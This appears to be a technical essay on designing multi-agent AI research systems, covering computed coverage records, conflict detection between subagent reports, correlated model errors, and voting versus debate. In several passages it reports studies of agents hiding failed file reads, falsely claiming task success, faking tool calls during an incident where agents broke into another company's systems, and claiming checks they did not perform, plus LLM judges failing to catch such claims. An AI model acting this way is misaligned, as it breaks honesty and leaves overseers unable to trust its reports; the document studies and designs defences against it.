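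Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. This supports giving every required field a value that means failure. Fields without one may do harm. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents that couldn't read the file they needed failed to report the problem in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of cases. Strict output formats made concealment more common, possibly because some were multiple-choice and left no obvious place to report that the file wouldn't open.

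A status line works when the agent has one fact to fetch and the latest tool result shows the failure. It would probably help much less in a review of 519 documents, where the agent has to remember which ones it never opened. The agents in OverclaimBench were asked directly to describe their scope, and most of those with gaps in their coverage still didn't disclose them.

### Can another model catch a false report?

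A lead agent could pass the subagent's log to a second model and ask whether the work is finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on customer service tasks where a program can check the outcome in a database. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has changed a booking when the database shows no change.

Agents claimed success in 35.6% of 1,730 failed runs. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telephone support, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Agents might make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one type of task with only 15 false claims.

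Five models judged the runs under several sets of instructions. Their best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and giving them the full task specification didn't raise it. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple program trained on word patterns reached 0.83. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it found most suspicious, the program caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did worse when moved between airline and retail tasks. It could therefore select reports for checking but not replace the check.

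In Advani's second set of tests, on personal apps such as email and shopping, agents had to write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success", and Advani excluded them because their answers were uninformative. When the other two failed a task and recorded a status, they wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. The tests used old models, including GPT-4o, but developers can check for the same fault by seeing whether a subagent has ever reported a status other than "complete".

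### Coverage computed from the log

Neither the subagent's memory nor another model's opinion is a sound basis for the coverage record. The software can fill in most of it from the tool log:

1. Before the subagent starts, the software saves the list of assigned items.
2. While the subagent works, the software logs each tool call with its full output, including errors and any notice that the output was cut short.
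3. When the subagent is ready to report, a program compares the log with the list. For each item, it records whether any text reached the subagent's context, and what share of the lines did.
4. The program lists every search with its exact terms, location and number of results.
5. The subagent receives the list of gaps and writes a reason for each one, or goes back and fills it.
6. The software attaches the computed record to the report, where the subagent can't change it.

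OverclaimBench's method for matching lines would work for the third step, and it needs no model. The fifth step, like Ko and colleagues' running list, shows the agent the gap while it can still act on it. The subagent has to give the reasons for the gaps, because a log can show that B never opened the release notes, but not whether B thought them irrelevant, forgot them or ran out of time. If there are hundreds of gaps, the report can give the count and the main groups, with the full list in a file.

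Saving the list before the work begins matters because a missing item otherwise leaves no trace. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this rule to records of agent evaluations. Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 assignments in advance and had a program compare the finished records with it. The program confirmed full coverage when every record was present. When one was withheld, it returned a verdict of inconclusive coverage instead of silently reporting on the other 29.

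The software must also keep the log out of the agents' reach. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

For a set of files, the computed record can be close to complete. On the open web, there is no full list of what the subagent should have read, so the program can report which queries the subagent ran and which pages it opened, but not what percentage of the relevant material those pages cover. Permissions cause a similar problem inside a company, because some systems hide the existence of files that an agent isn't allowed to see. In both cases, the lead agent has to judge how likely the search was to succeed.

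A log also can't show that the subagent understood what it opened. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines, which a line count would reveal. But even when all the lines relevant to a defect had appeared in their context, agents failed to report it 16.8% of the time, and a line count can't detect that. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked whether it was ready to approve. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suspect the model recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

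Subagent B could make the same mistake with the manual. If most databases encrypt backups the same way, B might describe the usual method instead of the one in the manual, even though the log would show that it had read the whole chapter. An exact quotation in the evidence field could expose the mistake.

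## How can the lead agent tell that two reports conflict?

If subagent A answers yes and subagent B answers no, the lead agent will notice that the reports differ, but it still has to find out whether both answers are about the same fact. Many other conflicts are easier to miss, because the claims use different words or only one of the subagents investigated the question.

### When do two claims conflict?

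Two claims conflict if they can't both be true. A lead agent comparing reports will find five cases, only some of which are conflicts.

| Case | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | "The community edition of 4.2 encrypts backups." "The community edition of 4.2 does not encrypt backups." | One of the claims is false. |
| Different numbers | One subagent gives the licence fee as $400 a month, the other as $520. | One figure may be wrong, or they may differ in date, currency or what they include. |
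| Incompatible implications | "The community edition encrypts backups." "Encrypting a backup requires the key manager, which only paid editions include." | The claims can't both be true, although neither denies the other outright. |
| Silence | One subagent reports that encryption needs a separate licence. The other doesn't mention licences. | There is a possible conflict only if the silent subagent looked where a licence would appear. |
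| Apparent conflict | "Version 4.2 encrypts backups." "Version 4.1 does not encrypt backups." | Both claims can be true. |

Three claims can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. In an example from *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025), one document says that a family always takes its winter vacation in the tropics. A second says that the family skis every winter, and a third says that it has a strict policy of one vacation a year, always in winter. Any two of these could be true together, but all three can't, so a lead agent that compares documents only in pairs would miss the conflict.

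*KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle conflicting information, sorts conflicts by where the information comes from. A user's statement may contradict common knowledge, it may not match a tool's output, or the agent's sources may be stale, incomplete or inconsistent with each other. Two conflicting reports are usually of the last kind. But the lead agent should also compare each report with the user's question, since reports can agree with each other and still not fit the question.

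### Matching claims step by step

To find conflicts systematically, the lead agent can put the claims into a common form:

1. It splits each report into claims that can be true or false by themselves. If the output specification required separate claims, the subagents have already done this.
2. It writes each claim as a record with six fields: subject, property, value, date, version and scope. Scope covers any other condition, such as the edition or the country. If the report leaves a field open, the lead agent writes "not stated" and doesn't guess.
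3. It matches records that have the same subject and property, even if the subagents used different names for them.
4. It compares the values, after converting units and currencies.
5. For each mismatch, it looks up the evidence to fill in missing dates, versions and scopes. It also looks up the coverage record to see whether a subagent that reported "no", or nothing, had searched where the answer would be.
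6. It labels each mismatch as real, apparent or undetermined, and notes what information is missing.

Let C stand for the conditions under which a claim is meant to hold, meaning its dates, versions and scope. Two claims about the same subject and property conflict if

C₁ ∩ C₂ ≠ ∅ and v₁ and v₂ cannot both hold

The first part requires at least one situation that both claims cover. The second is needed because two different values can both be true. For example, a database can support two encryption methods, so two subagents that each name a different one may both be right. If a field is blank, the lead agent can't tell whether the conditions overlap, and the mismatch stays undetermined until someone fills it in.

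Matching on subject and property also saves work. Ten reports with ten claims each produce 4,950 possible pairs of claims, most of them unrelated. A program can compare the values once the records match, but a language model usually has to do the matching, because one manual may call the feature "encrypted backups" and another "protected dumps". Matching can't catch claims about different properties that have incompatible implications. For a decisive fact, the lead agent should also list every claim that bears on it and check whether they could all be true at once.

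The lead agent can describe a conflict briefly. In *ORBITER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program writes a "disagreement report" when several models rank the options for a courier's next delivery differently. The report gives the leading candidate, its main rival and the trade-off between them.

### What A and B disagree about

Neither subagent mentioned a version or an edition in its claim, so the lead agent has to take them from the evidence:

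| Field | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The database | The database |
| Property | Supports encrypted backups | Supports encrypted backups |
| Value | Yes | No |
| Date | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Scope | Edition not stated | Community edition |

The versions differ, so both claims can be true. They may even support each other. If the release notes list backup encryption as new in version 4.2, that implies version 4.1 lacked it, as B reported.

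The company still doesn't have its answer. Suppose it plans to install the community edition of version 4.2:

| | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Community edition | No, according to B | No answer |
| Paid edition | No answer | Probably yes, according to A |

The vendor may have added encryption to every edition of 4.2 or only to the paid one. A and B could both be right in either case, so neither report answers for the community edition of 4.2. A lead agent that took this for a real conflict might side with A because its source is newer, and the company would then move its payment records to a product that may not encrypt the backups. The lead agent should instead ask the narrower question that neither subagent answered. (It also shouldn't treat B's "no" for version 4.1 as certain, because B had read only one chapter of the manual.)

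### Why most errors never show up as conflicts

The lead agent could see that A and B disagreed only because it had asked them both the same question. Lead agents normally avoid this because it doubles the work. When only one subagent looks into each fact, the lead agent usually has no second claim to compare with the first, so the reports can contain many errors without conflicting.

It makes sense to pay for a second subagent when the fact is decisive. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each subagent gets it wrong with probability e = 0.10. If their errors are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

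2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18

When the first subagent is wrong, the second is right 90% of the time, so it exposes 90% of the first one's errors.

Errors are often not independent. The correlation between two agents' errors, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines it, is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − e²] / [e(1 − e)]

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the agents always fail together. With ρ = 0.5,

P(both wrong) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

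Each subagent is then wrong while the other is right 4.5% of the time, so the two disagree 9% of the time. Since each is wrong 10% of the time overall, comparing their reports exposes 45% (0.045/0.10) of the first one's errors.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of the first one's errors exposed | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
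| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 63% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 5.4% | 27% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Two subagents that rarely disagree may both be accurate, or they may be making the same mistakes, so fewer disagreements can be a bad sign. When they do disagree, the lead agent knows where to look but not which one is wrong, because two subagents with the same error rate are equally likely to be the one that made the mistake.

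### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kota (2026) tested a case close to this arithmetic in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta used the same search results to answer 1,189 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections and sports results. Each model was wrong about 18% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 to 0.69, depending on the pair. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 63% to 77% of the time, so a second model would have exposed only 23% to 37% of the first one's errors.

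All three gave the same answer to 978 questions, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, at the same error rates, all three would have been wrong on only about 7 questions.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking programs and verifying claims against evidence. It reports a "latent" correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to produce the verdicts. Between repeated samples from the same model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Between openly available models from different families, the mean was about 0.6.

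Latent correlations are higher than the ρ in the table. At a 10% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.32, so a second model would expose about 61% of the first one's errors. At a latent correlation of 0.84, ρ is about 0.56 and the share falls to 39%. A second run of the same model is therefore a weak check when both runs see the same material. Lan and colleagues' subagents are all the same model, as in many systems.

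Choosing a model from another company may help less than developers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two accurate models are more likely to both give the right answer, which counts as a shared error when the key is wrong. Li and Hai found no clear effect of belonging to the same model family after adjusting for the task and the models' ability.

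In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents' successes and failures were much more correlated on two tests of factual knowledge, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, than on tests of mathematics and reasoning. The payments company's question is factual, so its agents are more likely to fail together. The correlation was also often higher when agents passed their answers along a chain or debated them than when they worked separately, so the lead agent shouldn't show A's report to B before B has answered.

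*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which two models had to return the hazard codes for chemical substances. If their errors had been independent, both models would have failed in about three of the same runs, but there were no such runs. However, one model's failures all came from one of the seven substances and the other's came from three, and two sets of those sizes picked at random have a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping. The lack of shared failures is therefore weak evidence that the models' errors were independent.

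In the studies by Kota and by Li and Hai, the models all judged the same material. Two subagents that search separately may find different documents, which would make shared errors less likely. But they may also send similar queries to the same search engine and read the same page.

The lead agent can make shared errors easier to detect by asking for a value instead of a yes or no. In the payments example, it could ask which versions and editions encrypt backups. Two subagents that are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question, but they may name different versions. Suppose both are wrong 5.5% of the time, as before, and give the same wrong value in 60% of those cases, the higher of the rates Kim and colleagues measured. They would then agree on a wrong answer only 3.3% of the time, and the second subagent would expose 67% of the first one's errors instead of 45%. This assumes that the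 open question is no harder than the yes-or-no one.

### When two reports rest on one source

Two capable subagents will make the same mistake if they rely on the same incomplete evidence. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of the television show *Saturday Night Live*. The search had returned ten articles listing confirmed hosts, and none mentioned Powell. All three models answered no, but he did host. Their reasoning was sensible, and a fourth model with the same ten articles would probably have agreed.

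A shared source is harder to notice when the two reports cite different pages. A reseller's chart may copy the vendor's old brochure, and a blog post may copy the chart. If A cites the chart and B cites the blog post, the lead agent has two citations but only one source, the brochure, which may be out of date.

In Lan and colleagues' motorway run, a subagent reported that "multiple sources" confirmed which company led the motorway's construction consortium. It cited Wikipedia and the AARoads Wiki, and quoted the same phrase, "Fulton Hogan led consortium", for both. These wikis were also the sources that dated the early contract to January 2023, not May. The identical wording suggests that one wiki copied the other or that both copied something else, so the lead agent should count them as one source until it finds a difference.

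When two reports agree on a decisive fact, the lead agent can check whether they trace back to the same source. It compares the addresses of the pages they cite, then looks for shared wording or mistakes in the quoted passages, and finally opens the pages to see what each of them cites. It is often easier to avoid the problem by having the briefs assign different ways of checking the fact. If one subagent reads the vendor's documentation and the other tries to make an encrypted backup on a trial copy, they are unlikely to repeat the same error.

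Two subagents can also disagree while citing the same source. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with other information in it. Two subagents that cite different Wikipedia articles may therefore contradict each other even though both quoted accurately, and checking the quotations against the articles would not reveal the error.

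### How well do models detect contradictions?

The lead agent may overlook a conflict even when both claims are in its context. Gokul and colleagues planted contradictions in sets of documents and asked four models whether each set contained any. Claude 3 Sonnet, told to think step by step, did best. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 57% of the contradictions.

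Its reports of contradictions would be less reliable in ordinary use, where contradictions are rarer. In the test, 63% of the sets contained a contradiction, and the figures imply that it raised a false alarm on about 5% of the consistent sets. If only 9% of the sets contained a contradiction, which is the rate at which the two subagents disagree when ρ = 0.5, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

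Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect, and Llama 3.3 70B caught 89% of them. No model caught more than 46% of the contradictions within a single document. Instructing models to think step by step helped the Claude models but cut Llama 3.3 70B's overall detection rate from 54% to 20%, so developers should test the instruction on their own model before using it.

These models are now far out of date, and some of the contradictions they missed may not have been real. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 sets in which a third document was supposed to make two others incompatible. Gokul and colleagues conclude that the conflicts were subtle, but in one of their printed examples all three documents can be true. Two are identical paragraphs about a painter, and the third states that he devotes himself to a single pursuit.

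Newer tests suggest that an agent may notice a contradiction and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of the 68 runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7. These figures don't give the overall detection rate, because the study leaves out any runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and rescued the task.

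In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible but false document often led research agents to adopt its conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes even after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it. Stronger verification recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance.

*CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer together. When a subagent's text contradicted what was on the screen, weaker models followed the text, while stronger ones inspected the screen and cited what they found there. The gap between them was 31 to 65 percentage points. Yet even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of the actions needed to finish the job, often because they did not release a shared file lock or hand a task to a subagent. A lead agent that has found a conflict may similarly not send a subagent to investigate it. The software can prevent this by tracking unresolved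 mismatches and rejecting a final answer while a decisive one is still open.

### The motorway that three subagents agreed on

The first three subagents in the motorway run all named the Coomera Connector, so comparing their answers would have revealed no conflict. The lead agent checked the reports against the question, which treated the rail and motorway consortia as one, and noticed that the two had only Fulton Hogan in common.

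The lead agent considered whether "consortium" in the question might loosely mean the company in charge. That reading would work only if Fulton Hogan had led both consortia, so the lead agent asked a new subagent to find out who led each one. The subagent found a page on Fulton Hogan's own website stating that one of the company's project directors had headed the rail venture. The lead agent kept its answer, which now had better support than three matching reports had given it. The check took little work because the lead agent asked only about the doubtful link instead of repeating the whole search.

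Lan and colleagues present the run as an example of a lead agent using its own judgment, and on this point it is a good one. But the lead agent's final explanation contains other inconsistencies that it didn't catch:

- It dates the public announcement of the name "Coomera Connector" to August 2025, but it also quotes a parliamentary answer from 2021 that uses the name.
- It rejects the M12 motorway partly because that road was not under construction in late 2025, and then gives its opening date as March 2026. A motorway that opens in March was almost certainly under construction a few months earlier.
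- It puts the rise in cost from $1.53 billion down to a 40% overrun, which would make about $2.1 billion. The headline of a news article in its own list of references gives $3.4 billion for the same stage of the road.

None of these contradictions changes the answer, but the second weakens the case against a rival candidate. Each occurs within a single text, and the models that Gokul and colleagues tested detected this kind least often. The lead agent could have caught them by splitting its own draft into claims and matching those as well.

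## Does voting or discussion among the agents settle a disagreement?

Suppose the lead agent asks the narrower question of whether the community edition of version 4.2 encrypts backups, and its two subagents still disagree. It could ask more subagents and take the most common answer, or let the subagents read each other's reports and argue. With either method, the lead agent doesn't have to open a document itself.

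### Three procedures

In majority voting, several subagents answer the same question without seeing each other's work. A program counts how many gave each answer and returns the most common one, using a fixed rule to break ties.

Confidence-weighted voting adds up weights instead. If subagent i gives answer yᵢ with weight wᵢ, the program returns the answer a with the largest total

S(a) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the subagents with yᵢ = a

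If every weight is 1, this is majority voting. Using stated confidence as the weight can mislead. If one subagent says yes at 0.95 and two say no at 0.50, "no" wins by 1.00 to 0.95, even though a confidence of 0.50 on a yes-or-no question means the subagent has no idea. The weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence, avoids this because it is 2.94 at 0.95 and 0 at 0.50. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying odds, so it again requires calibrated confidences and independent errors.

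Discussion, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, takes several rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. The software shows each agent the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.
5. A decision rule turns the final answers into one.

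Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems use one of three decision rules: a majority vote, a consensus of all the agents, or a decision by a separate agent, the judge, that reads the answers. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) puts consensus at 20.6% and a judge's evaluation of the arguments at 13.4%.

### When is a majority more reliable than one agent?

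The French mathematician Condorcet worked this out in 1785 for voters who judge independently. If each of three agents is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority decides. If each agent is right 70% of the time, the vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). If each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than asking one agent. With five agents, the figures are 83.7% and 31.7%. Adding voters amplifies each agent's tendency to be right or wrong, so a yes-or-no vote helps only on questions that a single agent usually gets right.

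Agents disagree more on hard questions, so the majority is often less reliable on contested questions than a single agent is overall. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on easy questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 84%. Three agents will split on 14% of the easy questions and 72% of the hard ones, so hard questions make up 56% of the contested ones. The majority is right on only 64% of contested questions. A question may be hard because the evidence is misleading. If most web pages about the database describe the paid edition, each new subagent will probably find one of those pages and vote yes.

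When three independent agents, each right with probability p, split two to one, the majority is also right with probability p. (Two agents are right and one wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the reverse has probability 3p(1 − p)², so the majority is right in a share p of all splits.) So if the lead agent sends a third subagent to break the tie between A and B, the result is only as reliable as one subagent's answer to that question. A tie-breaker can give the payments company the 0.90 it needs only if each subagent is right more than 90% of the time on this question, and the disagreement is a reason to doubt that.

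Unanimous answers are more informative than split ones. If three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a probability p = 0.70 of being right, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree (0.343/0.370). For routine facts, the lead agent could accept unanimous answers and investigate the splits.

All of this assumes independent errors, and shared errors remove much of the benefit. If three agents at 70% always make the same mistakes, the vote is also right 70% of the time. If they all give one shared answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, their correlation is 0.5, slightly below what Kota measured. The vote is then right 74.2% of the time, which is half the gain over one agent that fully independent errors would give. Copies of one model can act alike even when nothing constrains them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*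 (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.

Voting works better when wrong votes are split among several answers. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and each agent picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If ties are broken at random, a vote among three agents is right 44.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% on a yes-or-no question that each agent gets right 40% of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that with enough independent agents, the most probable answer almost always wins, even if its probability is well below one half. This is another reason to ask subagents which editions encrypt backups and not just whether the database does.

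### How do votes and discussions compare in tests?

Three studies compare a vote on independent answers with plain discussion. Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven tests, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used five agents, on six tests, with five rounds of discussion. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over 20 answers with a discussion among four agents, using the same computing budget for both.

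| Study | Model | Vote, average score | Discussion, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| 2025, seven tests | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| January 2026, six tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| January 2026, six tests | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| October 2026, eight tests | Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| October 2026, eight tests | OLMo-3-7B | 58.2% | 60.1% |

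The 2025 figures are for the best plain form of discussion, which lasted two rounds in both cases. Longer discussions did worse. Choi and colleagues also tried having a central agent merge the others' answers after each round. After two rounds, this averaged 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, worse than a single agent working alone (72.1% and 62.0%). A lead agent that blends conflicting reports into a compromise is doing something similar.

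The results behind these averages varied widely between tests. On arithmetic, five Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of discussion, while a single agent scored 81%. Voting suits arithmetic because wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. With arithmetic and school mathematics excluded, Qwen scored about 70% with two rounds of discussion and 69% with voting, while Llama's vote kept a lead of 1.4 points. Differences that small could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, scored practically the same with voting and discussion on the two tests it was given.

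Discussion's lead over voting in the October 2026 study is also less reliable than it looks, because most of it comes from a few sets of questions. For Qwen3-4B, removing 60 questions on morality, where discussion scored 50% and voting 30%, cuts the lead from 3.2 points to 0.8. For OLMo, the lead does not depend on those questions, but most of it comes from two other sets of 60 questions each.

The benefit of discussion may still depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion brought little or no gain over voting for the older Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain for Qwen3-4B. Newer models may be better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. But even Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the models that run commercial agents today, and all three studies used standard test questions without web search. Subagents that have read different documents have more information to exchange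 than agents that have answered the same test question.

### Why might talking leave accuracy unchanged?

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. The agent keeps a count for each possible answer. An answer's share of the total is both the agent's belief in that answer and the probability that the agent gives it. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it has seen.

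Let the total count be A and the agent's belief in the right answer p, so that the right answer has a count of Ap. The agent sees n answers. If the agents that gave them hold the same average belief p, then np of the answers are right on average, and the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (Ap + np)/(A + n) = p

For example, an agent with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one has p = 0.70. If it sees ten answers and seven are right, the counts become 14 and 6, and p is still 0.70. If nine are right, p rises to 0.80, and if five are right, it falls to 0.60. Individual discussions drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays where it began, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts.

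The result is about each agent's accuracy, but the final vote can become less accurate even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If discussion then makes them always agree but doesn't change how often each is right, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from, which holds if all start alike and see every answer. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this proof alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a majority vote. The two proofs don't contradict each other, because they make different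 assumptions about how agents update. Which one applies depends on whether agents give right answers more weight than wrong ones, which is an empirical question.

Zhu and colleagues prove that confidence could supply that extra weight. If agents count answers in proportion to confidence, and right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example above, suppose each right answer adds 0.8 to its count and each wrong one adds 0.6. The counts become 12.6 and 4.8, and p rises to 0.72. But untrained agents' confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are right, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence that other agents state.

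They also made the first answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping the five that included the most distinct answers. With both changes, Llama scored 35.2% on GPQA, the set of graduate-level questions, compared with 29.0% for a majority vote. Agents that had varied first answers and were trained to pick the best answer, but had no confidence figures, scored 35.0%, so the confidence figures added very little, at least on this test.

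Choi and colleagues also tried simpler ways to influence the discussion. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. These raised Qwen's average to as much as 76.3%, still below the 76.9% from voting without any discussion. When they used the answer key to freeze every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, the average rose to about 83%. This shows that agents had often given right answers during the discussions and then switched to wrong ones.

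### How many right minorities must a discussion rescue?

Zhao and colleagues split the net gain of discussion over voting into three parts:

G = H·R + N·I − V·L

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the agents get right after discussion. N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these that the agents get right after discussion. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that the agents get wrong after discussion.

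In one of their Qwen3-4B experiments, the agents' first vote was right on 72.3% of 300 questions, and a minority of agents had the right answer on another 11.7%. If discussion turned 5% of the right votes wrong, accuracy would fall by 3.6 points. To make up for that, the group would have to switch to the right answer on 31% of the questions where a minority had it, unless discussion also produced right answers that no agent had at the start.

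In that experiment, discussion did better. By the fifth round, the vote was right on 76.3% of the questions. But the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. The agents had converged so much that when the majority was wrong, almost no agent still had the right answer. A lead agent that saw only the last round could not have recovered the right answers lost during discussion. The software should therefore save every agent's first answer and show it to whoever makes the decision.

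Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step after every round to check that the gain came from interaction and not from a better way of judging the answers. Across several groups of agents and tests, this step scored 76.5% on the first answers and 78.5% on the third-round answers, so interaction added about two points.

### Does it matter how the discussion ends?

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) always let the agents discuss first and varied only the decision rule. With Llama 3 8B, voting rules beat consensus rules by an average of 13.2% on reasoning tests, while consensus rules did better by 2.8% on knowledge tests. They recommend choosing the rule to suit the task.

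Results with a larger model weaken that advice. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a master's thesis posted online in July 2026, reports the same comparison for Llama 3 70B. With the small model, about two-thirds of voting's advantage came from murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. Kaesberg notes that the small model had trouble following the instructions for these mysteries in the consensus condition. With the 70B model, voting scored 59.6% on them and consensus 60.9%. The advantage of consensus on knowledge tests also became uneven, with voting ahead on one of the three.

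The 70B model gained little from any form of discussion. A single agent that reasoned step by step matched or beat every decision rule on four of the seven tests. On the murder mysteries it scored 66.8%, while the best rule, a judge, scored 64.2%. But the judge scored highest on questions that need several steps of reasoning, with 82.9% to the single agent's 78.2%. These models date from 2024, but the results are a reason not to assume that discussion will help a strong model because it helped a weak one.

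One difference between voting and consensus persisted with the larger model. On a reading test in which some passages don't contain the answer, voting scored 69.9 overall and consensus scored 56.4. In the detailed breakdown, which covers the small model, consensus did better when the passage had no answer, and stricter consensus helped more. Kaesberg explains that a trick question can lead some agents to propose a plausible answer, which the others may then vote for. Requiring every agent to agree makes that less likely. This matters for the payments company because there may be nothing in the documents about whether the community edition encrypts backups, in which case the right answer is "could not establish".

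Giving agents more freedom in voting can keep them from reaching a decision. Under approval voting, which lets an agent support as many answers as it likes, 59% of the small model's discussions in one set ended without a decision. The agents approved most of the answers, which led to ties.

In Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, more rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it. Having every agent draft an answer before reading anyone else's improved scores by up to 3.3%. A lead agent that allows discussion should therefore collect independent reports first and keep the discussion short.

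### How discussions go wrong

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the tasks included finance, medicine, ethics and programming. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

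Agents made reasoning mistakes in 35% of both successful and failed discussions. But afterwards, they agreed too early in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones, and they held on to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones. Many failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

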